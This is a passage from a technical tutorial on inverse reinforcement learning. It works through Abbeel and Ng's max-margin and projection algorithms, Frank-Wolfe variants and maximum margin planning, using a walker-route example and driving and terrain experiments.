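The next reward's weights are w = μE − m, the difference between the expert's feature expectations and the running point m, and t is the length of this difference. Because m is always a weighted average of the feature expectations found so far, some mixture of the policies achieves it. In the projection version, adding a new policy shrinks the shares of all the older ones by the same factor, so their proportions relative to each other never change. The max-margin version recomputes all the proportions in every round.

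### Both searches from route A

Suppose each search starts from route A and chooses the best of the four routes in step 4. The table gives each reward's direction, the value of t, and the best route under that reward.

| Round | Max-margin reward | t | Best route | Projection reward | t | Best route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3.16 | B | (3, 1) | 3.16 | B |
| 2 | (1, 4) | 1.70 | C | (1, 4) | 1.70 | C |
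| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.71 | E | (5, 3) | 1.20 | E |
| 4 | no unique answer | 0 | | (0, 0) | 0 | |

In round 1, A falls short of E by 3 in shade and 1 in quiet, and both algorithms use (3, 1) as the reward weights. B scores higher than E under this reward, so they add B to the search. The mixture of A and B closest to E takes A with probability 6/17 and B with probability 11/17. This mixture falls short of E by 0.41 in shade and 1.65 in quiet, a ratio of 1 to 4, so the next reward weights are (1, 4). C is the best route under that reward.

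The two versions diverge in round 3. Max-margin can combine A, B and C in any proportions, and the combination nearest to E leaves out A and gives B and C equal probability, falling short of E by (0.5, 0.5). The projection version has to keep A and B in the ratio 6 to 11 and can vary only the share of C. It ends up with 22% A, 39% B and 39% C. Route A has no shade, so this mixture falls further short of E in shade (1.03) than in quiet (0.62), and the reward points along (5, 3).

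E is the best route under both rewards, so both searches have found the walker's own route and will stop at the next check. But among the new routes, the all-quiet route Y beats the all-shade route X under (1, 1), and X beats Y under (5, 3). The rankings differ even though both searches used the same expert, started from the same route and found the same policies in the same order.

Round 4 yields no usable reward. With E on the list, the smallest margin can't exceed zero, and every consistent reward achieves zero, including the all-zero one. In the projection version, the residual is exactly zero. A usable reward has to come from an earlier round, usually the last one in which w was nonzero.

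### The initial policy

Abbeel and Ng allow any policy as the starting point. If the projection version starts from C, the first reward is (2, −1), under which B is best. The point on the line from C to B nearest the expert is (2.5, 2.5), so the next reward is (1, 1), under which E is best. If it starts from B, the first reward is (−1, 2), but the result is the same. The projection version therefore favours Y if it starts from B or C, and X if it starts from A. If it starts from E, the residual is immediately zero, so there is no reward to report.

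Max-margin reaches (1, 1) from A, B or C only because it has to find both B and C before E becomes the best answer. In general, its result can depend on where the search starts. Suppose E had just two rivals, with totals (1, 2) and (2, 1). A search that starts from the first gets the reward (2, 1), and one that starts from the second gets (1, 2). E is best under either reward, so each search stops after maximising the margin over only one rival. The first reward ranks X above Y by 8 to 5, but the second ranks Y above X by 10 to 4.

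### What the reward is for

*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) describes the method in a way that explains this behaviour. The worst gap between a policy's performance and the expert's, across all weights of Euclidean length at most 1, equals the Euclidean distance between their feature expectations. This follows from the same duality that gave the best margins in the last section. Matching the expert's feature expectations therefore minimises the worst-case gap.

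On this reading, the w in each round is the reward under which the current mixture falls furthest short of the expert, so it depends on the mixture as much as on the expert. The projection version reached (5, 3) because its mixture still contained route A. A mixture with different faults would have produced a different reward from the same walker.

### What the theory guarantees

Suppose the search ends with a mixture whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's. For true weights w whose L1 norm is at most 1,

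|w·μ(mixture) − w·μE| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × distance ≤ ‖w‖₁ × distance ≤ ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because a vector's Euclidean length never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The mixture's value is therefore within ε of the expert's, whichever permitted reward is the true one. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the shortfall grows in proportion to the largest approximation error.

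The inequality also shows that the guarantee holds even though the theory limits the L1 norm of the weights while the algorithm searches an L2 ball, a mismatch that Abbeel and Ng acknowledge in a footnote. The L2 ball contains every weight vector that the theory allows, so a mixture that is good enough for every vector in the ball is good enough for every vector the theory allows. The ball also contains many vectors that the theory excludes, so the search guards against those rewards too. With 64 features, for example, the vector whose entries all equal 1/8 has an L2 norm of 1 but an L1 norm of 8.

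This makes the stopping rule stricter than it needs to be. In round 3 of the walker's max-margin search, the best margin is 0.71 under an L2 limit but only 0.5 under an L1 limit. With ε at 0.6, an L1 version would stop there, while the L2 version would continue. An L1 version would also need only linear programming.

Abbeel and Ng bound the number of rounds by showing that each one brings the mixture closer to the expert. Let r be the distance from the running point m to the expert μE, and D the distance from the new policy to the expert. The new policy is the best one under w = μE − m, so it does at least as well as the expert under w and lies level with the expert or beyond it in that direction. The line from m to the new policy must therefore pass within r × D/√(D² + r²) of the expert. In the walker's first round, r is 3.16 and D is 2.24, so the new distance can be at most 1.83, and it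 is 1.70.

When r is small compared with D, the factor D/√(D² + r²) is close to 1 and the bound allows very slow progress. With k features between 0 and 1, no two policies can be further apart than √k/(1 − γ). Putting this in for D gives a limit on the number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

This applies to both versions. Halving ε roughly quadruples it.

The second theorem deals with an expert whose feature expectations the observer has to estimate from m sampled trajectories. To get within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have

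m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

For 64 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of one tenth of a feature's largest possible total, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories. This number covers the worst case, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in their own experiments.

Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's true reward, and that its guarantees depend only on matching feature expectations. The guarantees therefore hold only in the original environment. When the four routes close and X and Y open, the mixture of old routes is no longer available, and a planner would have to rely on the weights. Neither theorem proves anything about those.

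### A mixture with no reward of its own

The algorithm returns every policy it has found. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer either inspect the policies and pick one that performs acceptably, or solve another quadratic program for the mixture nearest to the expert. In k dimensions, the nearest mixture needs at most k + 1 policies, so the designer has at most that many to inspect.

With a tolerance of 1, the walker's max-margin search stops in round 3, where t is 0.71, before solving for the best route under (1, 1). Its list therefore contains A, B and C but not E. The nearest mixture chooses B or C with equal probability, for average totals of (2.5, 2.5). If the walker's weights are positive and sum to 1, this mixture is worth exactly 0.5 less than E, which is within the tolerance.

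That mixture is the coin-flipper from the first section, whose behaviour no non-zero reward can explain while E is available. Under the reward (1, 1) the search had just computed, the mixture earns 5 and E earns 6. Reporting (1, 1) as the reward behind the output would be wrong, because an agent that pursued it would not choose the mixture. The designer who inspects policies one at a time has a different problem, because each policy comes with the reward of the round that produced it. B came from (3, 1) and C from (1, 4), but A was the arbitrary starting policy and came from no reward.

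A mixture matches the expert's feature expectations only on average over many runs. A single run follows one policy and may look nothing like the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) show how to replace the mixture with one stationary policy, whose choice of action depends only on the current state. The method averages the discounted frequency with which the component policies take each action in each state. The new policy then chooses actions in each state in proportion to those averages, and it has the same value as the mixture under every reward. Syed and colleagues note that this also works on the output of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms. The conversion does not supply a reward for the new policy.

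### Why the last residual is the least reliable

When the expert's totals are estimates, the later rewards tend to be less accurate than the earlier ones, even though the mixture improves from round to round. The residual, a difference between two vectors, shrinks as the search succeeds, while the error in the expert's totals stays the same size. An error of length e can rotate a residual of length r by up to arcsin(e/r), which is about 6 degrees if e is a tenth of r. If e is larger than r, the true residual could point in any direction.

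The proof of the sampling theorem splits the tolerance in two, allowing ε/2 for error in the expert's totals and ε/2 for the remaining residual. When the search stops, the residual is no longer than the error the theorem permits, so its direction may carry no information about the expert.

Suppose an observer overestimates the walker's shade by 0.1 and records totals of (3.1, 3). No mixture of the four routes has these totals. The projection search from A still finds B, C and E in that order, then moves all the way to E, provided the step α is capped at 1 so that the result remains a mixture. The residual is then (0.1, 0), which is entirely measurement error. B is the best route with this residual as the reward weights, so the search adds a little of B and settles at a mixture of 98% E and 2% B. The residual there is (0.08, 0.04), which points in the direction (2, 1), one edge of the wedge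 of consistent rewards.

If the observer overestimates quiet by 0.1 instead, the search settles at 98% E and 2% C, with a residual in the direction (1, 2), the other edge. The reward from the first error gives X a higher score than Y, 8 to 5, while the reward from the second gives Y a higher score than X, 10 to 4, even though both searches reproduce the walker's behaviour almost perfectly. A tolerance above 0.1 would have stopped both searches as soon as they reached E, but the reward from that final check would still have come entirely from the measurement error.

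### The gridworld experiments

Abbeel and Ng's first experiments used grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells. Each region had one feature, which recorded whether the agent was inside it. The agent could try to move in four directions, and 30% of attempts failed and sent it in a random direction. Each region's weight had a 10% chance of being drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and was otherwise zero. Abbeel and Ng then rescaled the weights to sum to 1 and discarded grids with fewer than two rewarding regions.

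With the expert's feature expectations known exactly, Abbeel and Ng ran both versions for 30 rounds and averaged the results over 40 runs. The two approached the expert at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster. It can be faster even though max-margin finds the mixture closest to the expert for any given set of policies and the projection version may not. The two versions try different rewards and so discover different policies, and a closer mixture in one round doesn't guarantee a more useful policy in the next.

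A second experiment varied the number of expert trajectories and averaged the results over 20 grids. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three simpler methods. One copied the expert's action in any state the expert had visited and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region. One of these matched the frequencies of the expert's actions there, and the other always took the expert's most common action. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the copying method needed. The two region-based methods never came that close, because one rule per region can't express the expert's policy. Specifying in advance which regions had non-zero rewards further reduced the number of trajectories their algorithm needed.

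In this comparison, Abbeel and Ng scored the algorithm by the value of the best policy in its output. Choosing that policy requires the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have, so a user who picked by eye or took the mixture could do somewhat worse. Both experiments measured only how well the learned policies performed. Abbeel and Ng had the true weights for every grid but did not compare them with the weights their algorithm found.

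### Five ways to drive

Abbeel and Ng do report weights for their driving experiment. One of the authors drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The car moved at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could use any lane or drive off the road on either side. Five features recorded which of these positions the car was in, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, in car lengths. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and Abbeel and Ng then chose a policy by inspection.

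The styles were "nice" (avoid collisions, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off-road), "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible), "right lane nice" (stay right but go off-road to avoid cars), "right lane nasty" (drive off-road on the right and return to hit cars) and "middle lane" (stay in the middle and ignore everyone). The learned policies resembled all five. These are the weights that Abbeel and Ng print, from the reward that produced each chosen policy:

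| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
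| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but repeat that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The signs of the collision weights fit the nice and nasty styles, and the middle-lane driver, who was nearly indifferent to crashing, has a collision weight close to zero. The lane weights are harder to read as preferences. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left, spending 20% of the time in the middle lane and 13% in the left, yet the two weights differ by only 0.0001. The right-lane-nasty driver spent 71% of the time off-road on the right and 29% in the right lane, yet the right lane has the slightly higher weight.

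The five position weights in each row add up to zero, apart from rounding, because in both versions of the algorithm w points from a mixture of earlier policies to the expert. The expert and the mixture are each always in one of the five positions, so if the expert spends more time than the mixture in some positions, it must spend less in others by the same total. A positive weight on a lane therefore means the expert used that lane more than the mixture did.

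This explains the odd entries. The nice driver's weights of 0.0078 for the middle lane and 0.0077 for the left mean that the mixture fell short of the demonstration by almost the same amount in both. The middle-lane driver never entered the left or right lane, so the demonstration doesn't distinguish between them. The right lane's weight is still nearly twice as negative, because the earlier policies in the search had spent more time there.

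The signs of the position weights are also partly an artefact. Since the car is always in exactly one position, adding 0.05 to all five weights adds 0.05 to the reward at every step and leaves the best policy unchanged. In the nice style, this change would make every position weight positive, including those for driving off-road.

The nice policy still drives nicely. It spends 23% of its time in the middle lane and 9% in the left, which is a clearer preference than the demonstrator's. The layout of the road probably accounts for much of that, since a car that leaves the right lane to pass someone reaches the middle lane first. If roadworks closed the right lane and the road were empty, the planner would have to choose between the middle and left lanes using only the difference of 0.0001 between their weights, although the demonstrator had a definite preference. The nine weights missing from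 the table wouldn't help, because they all concern the distance to the nearest car in the same lane and so treat the two lanes alike.

Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues later used a few demonstrated trajectories to infer the trade-offs between the costs in a robotic car's planner for driving in a parking lot (*Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, 2008).

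### Projection as a Frank-Wolfe algorithm

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the projection version is an instance of a general optimisation method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. The method minimises a convex function over a convex set, and is useful when optimising a linear objective over the set is easy but projecting onto the set is hard. In each round it finds the direction in which the function falls fastest, finds the point of the set that lies furthest in that direction, and moves part of the way towards that point.

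In apprenticeship learning, the set contains the feature expectations of all policies and their mixtures. Its corners come from deterministic policies, and there can be as many of these as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so computing the whole set is infeasible. The function to minimize is half the squared distance to the expert, ½‖x − μE‖². At the current point m, it falls fastest in the direction of the residual, μE − m. The furthest point of the set in that direction comes from the best policy for the reward with weights μE − m, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Abbeel and Ng's formula for α then gives the best distance to move toward that point. Zahavy and colleagues call the name "projection algorithm" ironic, since the advantage of the Frank-Wolfe method is that it avoids projecting onto the full set.

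Known results for Frank-Wolfe now apply, and they remove the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds, leaving k/((1 − γ)²ε²). The point in the set nearest to the expert is unique, and these results bound how fast m approaches it. But they don't determine the residual's direction, which depends on the side from which m approaches.

The method slows down near the solution partly because early policies stay in the mixture. In the walker's search, A was a poor starting point, but the projection version can reduce its share only by adding other routes. Zahavy and colleagues use a variant with "away steps", which keeps a list of the policies in the mixture and their shares. Each round, it compares a move towards the best policy under the current reward with a move away from the worst policy on the list, and takes the one that initially reduces the distance faster. An away step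 can remove a policy from the mixture altogether.

With away steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), which Zahavy and colleagues believe is the first such result for apprenticeship learning. The constant in the bound can still be large, because it depends on the width of the set and the smallest distance between a face and the corners outside it. For the four routes, these distances are 4.24 and 0.71, and the bound allows about 200 rounds to halve the squared distance to the expert, though the search needs only four.

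In experiments on a 5-by-5 grid and a three-lane driving simulator, each averaged over 10 runs, the variant got closer to the expert than the original method did in the same number of rounds. Zahavy and colleagues estimated feature expectations from simulated trajectories and used approximate reinforcement learning, and the variant's advantage grew as they made both the estimates and the reinforcement learning more accurate. They also analysed a version that relies on simulated trajectories throughout. Its number of trajectories per round has to grow with the square of the round number, because the residual's direction takes more data to estimate as the residual shrinks.

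Starting from A, the variant agrees with the projection version for two rounds and reaches the same mixture of A, B and C, with the same reward (5, 3). Reinforcement learning again returns E as the best route. But A is worth only 6 under this reward, against 23 for B and 17 for C, and moving away from A at first reduces the distance faster than moving towards E. The variant therefore removes A before moving towards E. That leaves B and C in nearly equal shares, with totals of (2.5125, 2.4875) and a residual in the direction (39, 41). E is also the best route under the reward (39, 41), and the next step moves all the way to E. This is the last non-zero reward, and under it Y beats X by 205 to 156. The variant was meant to speed up the search, but with the same expert and starting route it reverses the projection version's ranking of X and Y.

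## Maximum margin planning and its loss function

Abbeel and Ng's algorithms use each reward only as a step towards a good mixture of policies, so the rewards depend on where the search starts and how it moves. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) needed the reward itself in *Maximum Margin Planning*. They worked on outdoor robots, whose perception system turns sensor readings into terrain features and whose planner finds the lowest-cost path across a map of costs. They wanted to use example paths on a few maps to learn the rule that turns features into costs, and then apply that rule to new maps with new starts and goals, where only its weights carry over.

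Maximum margin planning (MMP) turns the choice of weights into an optimisation problem with exactly one solution, so the starting policy no longer affects the result. The designer instead supplies a loss function, which scores how far a policy departs from the demonstration, and a number λ, which sets how strongly the method keeps the weights small.

### The program

The training data consist of n demonstrations, each on its own map. For demonstration i, write μᵢ for the expert's feature expectations and Lᵢ(π) for the loss of a policy π. The loss is never negative, and it is zero for the demonstration itself. MMP chooses weights w and slacks ζᵢ to minimise

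(λ/2)‖w‖₂² + (1/n) Σ βᵢ ζᵢ^q

subject to, for every demonstration i and every policy π on its map,

w·μᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ w·μ(π) + Lᵢ(π)

If the slack is zero, the expert's reward must exceed each policy's reward by at least that policy's loss. This required gap, called the structured margin, is small for a policy that nearly copies the demonstration and large for one that differs greatly from it. Slack allows a smaller gap but adds a penalty that depends on the exponent q (1 or 2) and on a weight βᵢ for each demonstration.

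Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, note that the program must also keep w small, since scaling up w increases every positive margin. Abbeel and Ng fix the length of w and maximise the margin, whereas MMP fixes the margins and minimises the length. With equal losses, no slack and the same set of rival policies, both approaches give w the same direction.

A map can have an astronomical number of policies, but only the one that violates its constraint most affects the slack. At the optimum,

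ζᵢ = max over π of [w·μ(π) + Lᵢ(π)] − w·μᵢ

Putting this into the objective gives the hinge form, a convex function of w alone. The planner's loss is also at most the slack ζᵢ, because the policy it chooses under w is worth at least as much as the demonstration.

If the loss adds up over steps, with a separate loss for each state–action pair, finding the maximum is an ordinary planning problem whose reward at each step is w·φ plus the loss for that step. Ratliff and colleagues call this loss-augmented planning. The loss gives the planner a bonus for leaving the demonstrated path, so the weights must give that path enough reward to score highest despite the bonus.

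With linear slack (q = 1), the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. On each map, find the best policy under the reward plus the loss.
2. Subtract that policy's feature expectations from the expert's to get a difference vector dᵢ.
3. Update w ← w + α((1/n) Σ βᵢdᵢ − λw), where α is the step size.

The vector in step 3 is a negative subgradient, the counterpart of a downhill gradient for functions with kinks. A constant step size quickly brings w near the optimum, while a shrinking step size lets it converge to the optimum, but more slowly. Any fast planner can be used, such as A*, a standard shortest-path search. A* needs positive costs, so Ratliff and colleagues set any weight with the wrong sign to zero after each step. They also derive a single quadratic program with the same solution, but it needs a constraint for every state–action pair on every map, so it is impractical for large maps.

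Suppose the walker's losses are 1 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C, with λ = 0.1 and α = 1. The weights start at zero, so the first plan is C, the route with the largest loss. The update adds C's difference vector and gives (2, −1). Under these weights, B is worth 7 plus its loss of 1, more than any other route, so the second plan is B and the update gives 0.9 × (2, −1) + (−1, 2) = (0.8, 1.1). The third plan is C again. If the steps shrink over time, the weights converge to (3, 2).

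### What the loss does to the walker

When λ is close to zero and the expert can meet all the margins, the slack vanishes and MMP returns the shortest w for which w·d is at least as large as each rival's loss.

| Losses on A, B, C | Weights | Margins over A, B, C | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1) | 4, 1, 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 4 | (3, 2) | 11, 1, 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 1 | (2, 3) | 9, 4, 1 | 8 | 15 |
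| 10, 1, 1 | (2.71, 1.86) | 10, 1, 3.57 | 10.9 | 9.3 |

All four rewards explain the walker's choice of E, but they do not all rank X and Y the same way. A larger loss on C requires E to beat C by a larger margin. E has more shade than C and less quiet, so the weight on shade rises relative to the weight on quiet. Route A does not affect the wedge of consistent rewards, but a large enough loss on A still changes which reward is returned. In the last row, it reverses the ranking of X and Y.

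By choosing the losses, a designer can obtain any consistent reward w that lies in the cone spanned by the difference vectors, meaning that w is a sum of those vectors with non-negative coefficients. If each rival's loss is set to w·d, the margin w already gives, then w meets every requirement exactly. Any other weights v that meet the requirements have v·d ≥ w·d for every rival. Adding these inequalities, weighted by the coefficients of w, gives v·w ≥ w·w. So v cannot be shorter than w, and w is the hard-margin answer, the one without slack. Conversely, every hard-margin answer lies in that cone. The walker's cone spans 143 degrees and contains the whole wedge, so the designer can obtain any consistent direction for the walker.

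In practice, a general rule sets the loss for every route. For path planning, Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the states that the planner visits and the teacher did not. They found "somewhat better performance" when they smoothed this loss so that paths near the demonstration had a lower loss, though they give no figures. Smoothing probably helps because a path one cell to the side crosses almost the same terrain, so its difference vector is close to zero. A plain count still gives that path a high loss, so it requires a margin that no weights of moderate size can produce.

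Smoothing can change the reward too. Suppose A and B run one street over from E, and C runs across town. A count of unvisited streets gives all three a loss of 1 per step, or 4 in discounted total, and the reward points along (1, 1). A smoothed loss might give A and B 0.25 per step and C 1, for totals of 1, 1 and 4. The reward is then (3, 2), and X overtakes Y. The walker behaves the same way in both cases. The smoothed loss adds only information about where the streets are, which may have nothing to do with how much he values shade.

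The same thing happens when a designer uses the loss to pass on advice. Ratliff and colleagues suggest giving a high loss to state–action pairs known to be poor choices, which forces a large margin over them. Suppose C is a poor choice because it crosses a dangerous road, but no feature records the danger. With a high loss on C, the program has to produce the larger margin through the weights on shade and quiet, so the learned reward undervalues quiet everywhere.

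Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, propose a rule that leaves fewer choices to the designer. It picks the "incenter" of the cone of consistent rewards, the direction whose smallest angle to the cone's boundary is largest. This is equivalent to solving a hard-margin problem in which each rival's loss is the Euclidean length of its difference vector. For the walker, those losses are 3.16, 2.24 and 2.24, and the incenter points along (1, 1). The alternative "circumcenter" guards against the worst possible true reward by minimising the largest angle to any consistent reward, but the paper shows that computing it is intractable in general. With the incenter, finding the most violated constraint is no longer ordinary planning, because a Euclidean length does not add up over steps. The incenter also depends on the features' units.

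### Is a scaled margin better than a fixed one?

Some recent descriptions of max-margin IRL keep the margin constant. *Learning from Failures* (2025), a paper on language-model alignment, describes a constant margin such as 1 as arbitrary because it can be rescaled along with the weights. The choice of constant doesn't affect the direction of the hard-margin weights, but only as long as every rival has the same margin. Changing losses of 1, 1 and 1 to 4, 4 and 4 makes the weights four times longer without changing their direction, while changing them to 1, 1 and 4 does change it.

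Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a program in which the expert's action must beat every other action in every state by one unit, with a separate slack for each comparison. If all the comparisons hold without slack, these margins add up along any policy's path, so the expert's value exceeds that policy's by at least the discounted number of steps on which the two disagree. The fixed one-unit margin is therefore, in effect, a structured margin whose loss counts disagreements. The program is stricter than MMP with the same loss because it also covers states the expert never reaches.

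A designer can also use slack scaling, which leaves the margin at 1 and penalises violations more heavily for rivals with a higher loss. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich mention this alternative in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* but do not analyse it. For the walker, slack scaling gives (1, 1) under losses of 1, 1 and 4 for any λ up to 0.8, because (1, 1) needs no slack and the losses only affect the penalty on slack.

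The argument for scaling the margin itself comes from learning theory. Ratliff and colleagues consider a learner that plans a path, sees the correct one, updates its weights and moves to the next map. If some weights achieve all the margins, the learner's total loss over n maps grows at most about as fast as √(n log n), whatever the size of the maps. They note that if the margin did not grow with the loss, the bound would be much weaker and would worsen as the maps got larger.

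Experimental support comes from handwriting recognition, a task without planning. In the paper on subgradient methods, Ratliff and colleagues trained three versions of a recogniser on 600 examples and tested them on 5,500, in ten-fold cross-validation. The version with a structured margin had noticeably lower test error than the one with a constant margin, which did better than the one with no margin. The structured margin did best on both individual letters and whole words.

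### How much slack to allow

Raising λ increases the penalty on long weight vectors, so above some value of λ the optimal solution violates a margin. The table shows the results for the walker with losses of 1, 1 and 4 and linear slack.

| λ | Weights | Slack | E | B | Best route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to 0.2 | (3, 2) | 0 | 15 | 14 | E |
| 0.25 | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 12 | 11.5 | E |
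| 1/3 | (2, 1) | 1 | 9 | 9 | E and B tie |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 4 | B |
| 3 | (0.67, −0.33) | 2.33 | 1 | 2.33 | B |

Above λ = 1/3, the expert's route is no longer the best. The inferred walker ignores quiet at λ = 1 and dislikes it above that. From λ = 3 onwards, the weight vector's direction stays at (2, −1) and only its length shrinks.

This happens because a short weight vector produces small margins, so the rival with the largest loss has the largest shortfall. Under strong regularisation that rival, C, alone determines the reward, and w points along its difference vector, as it did for a single rival under an L2 limit. The first step of the subgradient method also gave (2, −1), so stopping the algorithm very early has a similar effect to a high λ. If the losses are equal, B and C fall short by the same amount, and the direction is (1, 1) for every λ.

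Squaring the slack (q = 2) makes the penalty for a tiny violation almost zero, so the program always allows some violation, and the answer is never exactly (3, 2) for a positive λ. Squaring also penalizes large violations more heavily, so the weights change more slowly as λ grows. E remains the best route up to λ = 2/3, and the direction reaches (1, 0) at λ = 4 and (2, −1) only at λ = 14.

Rescaling the losses can change the direction under linear slack, but not under squared slack. Under linear slack, quadrupling every loss has the same effect on the direction as quadrupling λ, so losses of 4, 4 and 16 give the direction (3, 2) only up to λ = 0.05. A designer who switches from kilometres to metres without adjusting λ could therefore get a different reward.

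### Imperfect and overlong demonstrations

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents slack as MMP's advantage over apprenticeship learning when the expert is suboptimal. In that case, Abbeel and Ng's program may return w = 0, whereas MMP can still compute an informative reward, depending on the loss.

Suppose the walker follows E but wanders a little, so his totals are (2.8, 2.8) instead of (3, 3). No non-zero reward makes this behaviour optimal while E is available. If A, B, C and E all have a loss of 1, MMP returns zero for every λ, because every non-zero choice of weights puts some route ahead of the walker and so increases the largest shortfall. If E instead has a loss of 0.1, because it almost coincides with what the walker did, MMP returns (0.9, 0.9) for λ up to 1/3, and E is the best route under those weights. So slack helps with this walker only because the loss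 is smaller for routes that resemble the demonstration.

A demonstration ten times as long as another has feature differences and losses about ten times as large, and so about ten times the slack. This gives it ten times the influence under linear slack and up to a hundred times under squared slack. Ratliff and colleagues correct for this with the weight βᵢ, which divides each penalty by the demonstration's length raised to the power q. Suppose a short walk has one rival with difference vector (−1, 2), and a walk ten times as long has one with (20, −10). Under linear slack and strong regularisation, the reward points along their sum, (19, −8), implying that the walker dislikes quiet. After the correction, the sum is (−1, 2) + (2, −1) = (1, 1).

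This correction doesn't help if the demonstrator's path is longer than any reward would justify. People often keep further from obstacles than the planner does. If all the ground nearby has the same features, a shorter path has a lower total cost whenever the ground's cost is positive, so the update keeps pushing that cost towards zero. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues show that one such path over grass can lower the cost of grass so far that the planner no longer reproduces a second example, which it could otherwise match. To counter this, they normalise the feature counts of the planned and demonstrated paths separately, so that the two cancel on uniform ground. They also try replacing the demonstration with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around it. Both changes lowered the loss on validation paths, provided the corridor was not too wide, although the corridor makes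 the problem non-convex.

### A prior other than zero

The penalty ‖w‖₂² pulls the weights towards zero, though people rarely expect them to be there. Ratliff and colleagues suggest penalising ‖w − w₀‖₂² instead, where w₀ is a prior guess at the weights. With λ close to zero, MMP then returns the weights nearest to w₀ that satisfy all the margin constraints.

Suppose the losses are all 1 and the prior is (5, 3). Its margins over A, B and C are 18, 1 and 7, so it already meets every requirement and MMP returns it unchanged. Without the prior, MMP returned (1, 1), which ranked X and Y the other way round. The prior's length matters as well as its direction. A prior of (0.5, 0.3) expresses the same preferences, but its margin over B is only 0.1, and the nearest weights that satisfy the constraints are (1, 1). A designer with an opinion about the trade-off between shade and quiet therefore has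 to express it on the scale of the losses.

With a prior, a high λ moves the weights towards w₀ instead of shrinking them towards the difference vector of the rival with the highest loss. So if w₀ lies strictly inside the wedge, E is still the best route even under very strong regularisation.

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use the same idea in a later method. They look for a cost function close to a prior one, and a policy that is optimal under that cost function and does at least as well as the expert. Without the regulariser that keeps the cost close to the prior, the method reduces to ordinary apprenticeship learning. Based on their experiments, they call the regulariser's role critical for both the costs and the policies.

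Hard constraints on w are a third way to add knowledge. Ratliff and colleagues give the example of requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another. For the routes, requiring shade to count for at least 1.5 times as much as quiet would decide the test pair in favour of X, whatever the losses are.

### Overhead images and laser maps

Ratliff and colleagues tested MMP on maps divided into cells, with moves to the eight neighbouring cells. They planned with A* and used squared slack and the length correction. They say only that they chose reasonable values for λ.

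Ratliff and colleagues' first experiment used one satellite image. They sorted its pixels into five colour classes and added blurred copies of the resulting features, so that each cell's features also described its surroundings. From a single example path that followed a road, MMP learned costs that kept the planner on roads in a different part of the image. From a single path that kept to the trees, it learned costs that kept the planner among trees. The images show a clear difference in behaviour, but the experiment is reported only qualitatively.

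The second experiment used laser readings from a helicopter, with averages and spreads of elevation, reflectance, colour and local shape as features. On a held-out region, the learned paths often matched the teacher's, and where they differed, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. The loss-augmented paths were generally worse than the final ones, as expected, because the planner receives a bonus during training for straying from the teacher's path. MMP also had a lower held-out loss than two alternatives, one of which learned costs from hand-labelled regions.

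Both experiments measured paths rather than weights. They show that one reasonable set of conventions produced useful costs on similar terrain but, apart from the remark about smoothing, not how much those costs would have changed under another loss or λ.

### Boosting in new features

MMP can only combine the features it receives, so the choice of features limits the rewards it can learn. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues extend MMP with MMPBoost, which builds new features during training. After fitting the weights, MMPBoost plans a loss-augmented path and collects the terrain features along that path and the demonstration. It then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, applies the classifier to every cell of every map, and adds the output as a new feature.

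The first test of MMPBoost used a greyscale overhead image, with only the image, five blurred copies and a constant as features. Linear MMP could learn only a nearly uniform cost, so the planner took straight paths. MMPBoost, using small regression trees, followed the demonstrations much more closely, and its first new feature was largely a road detector. The second test used 301 examples from a human operator driving a robot off-road, and MMPBoost started from features that engineers had built. Within a few rounds, its average loss was lower than that of a cost system engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing.

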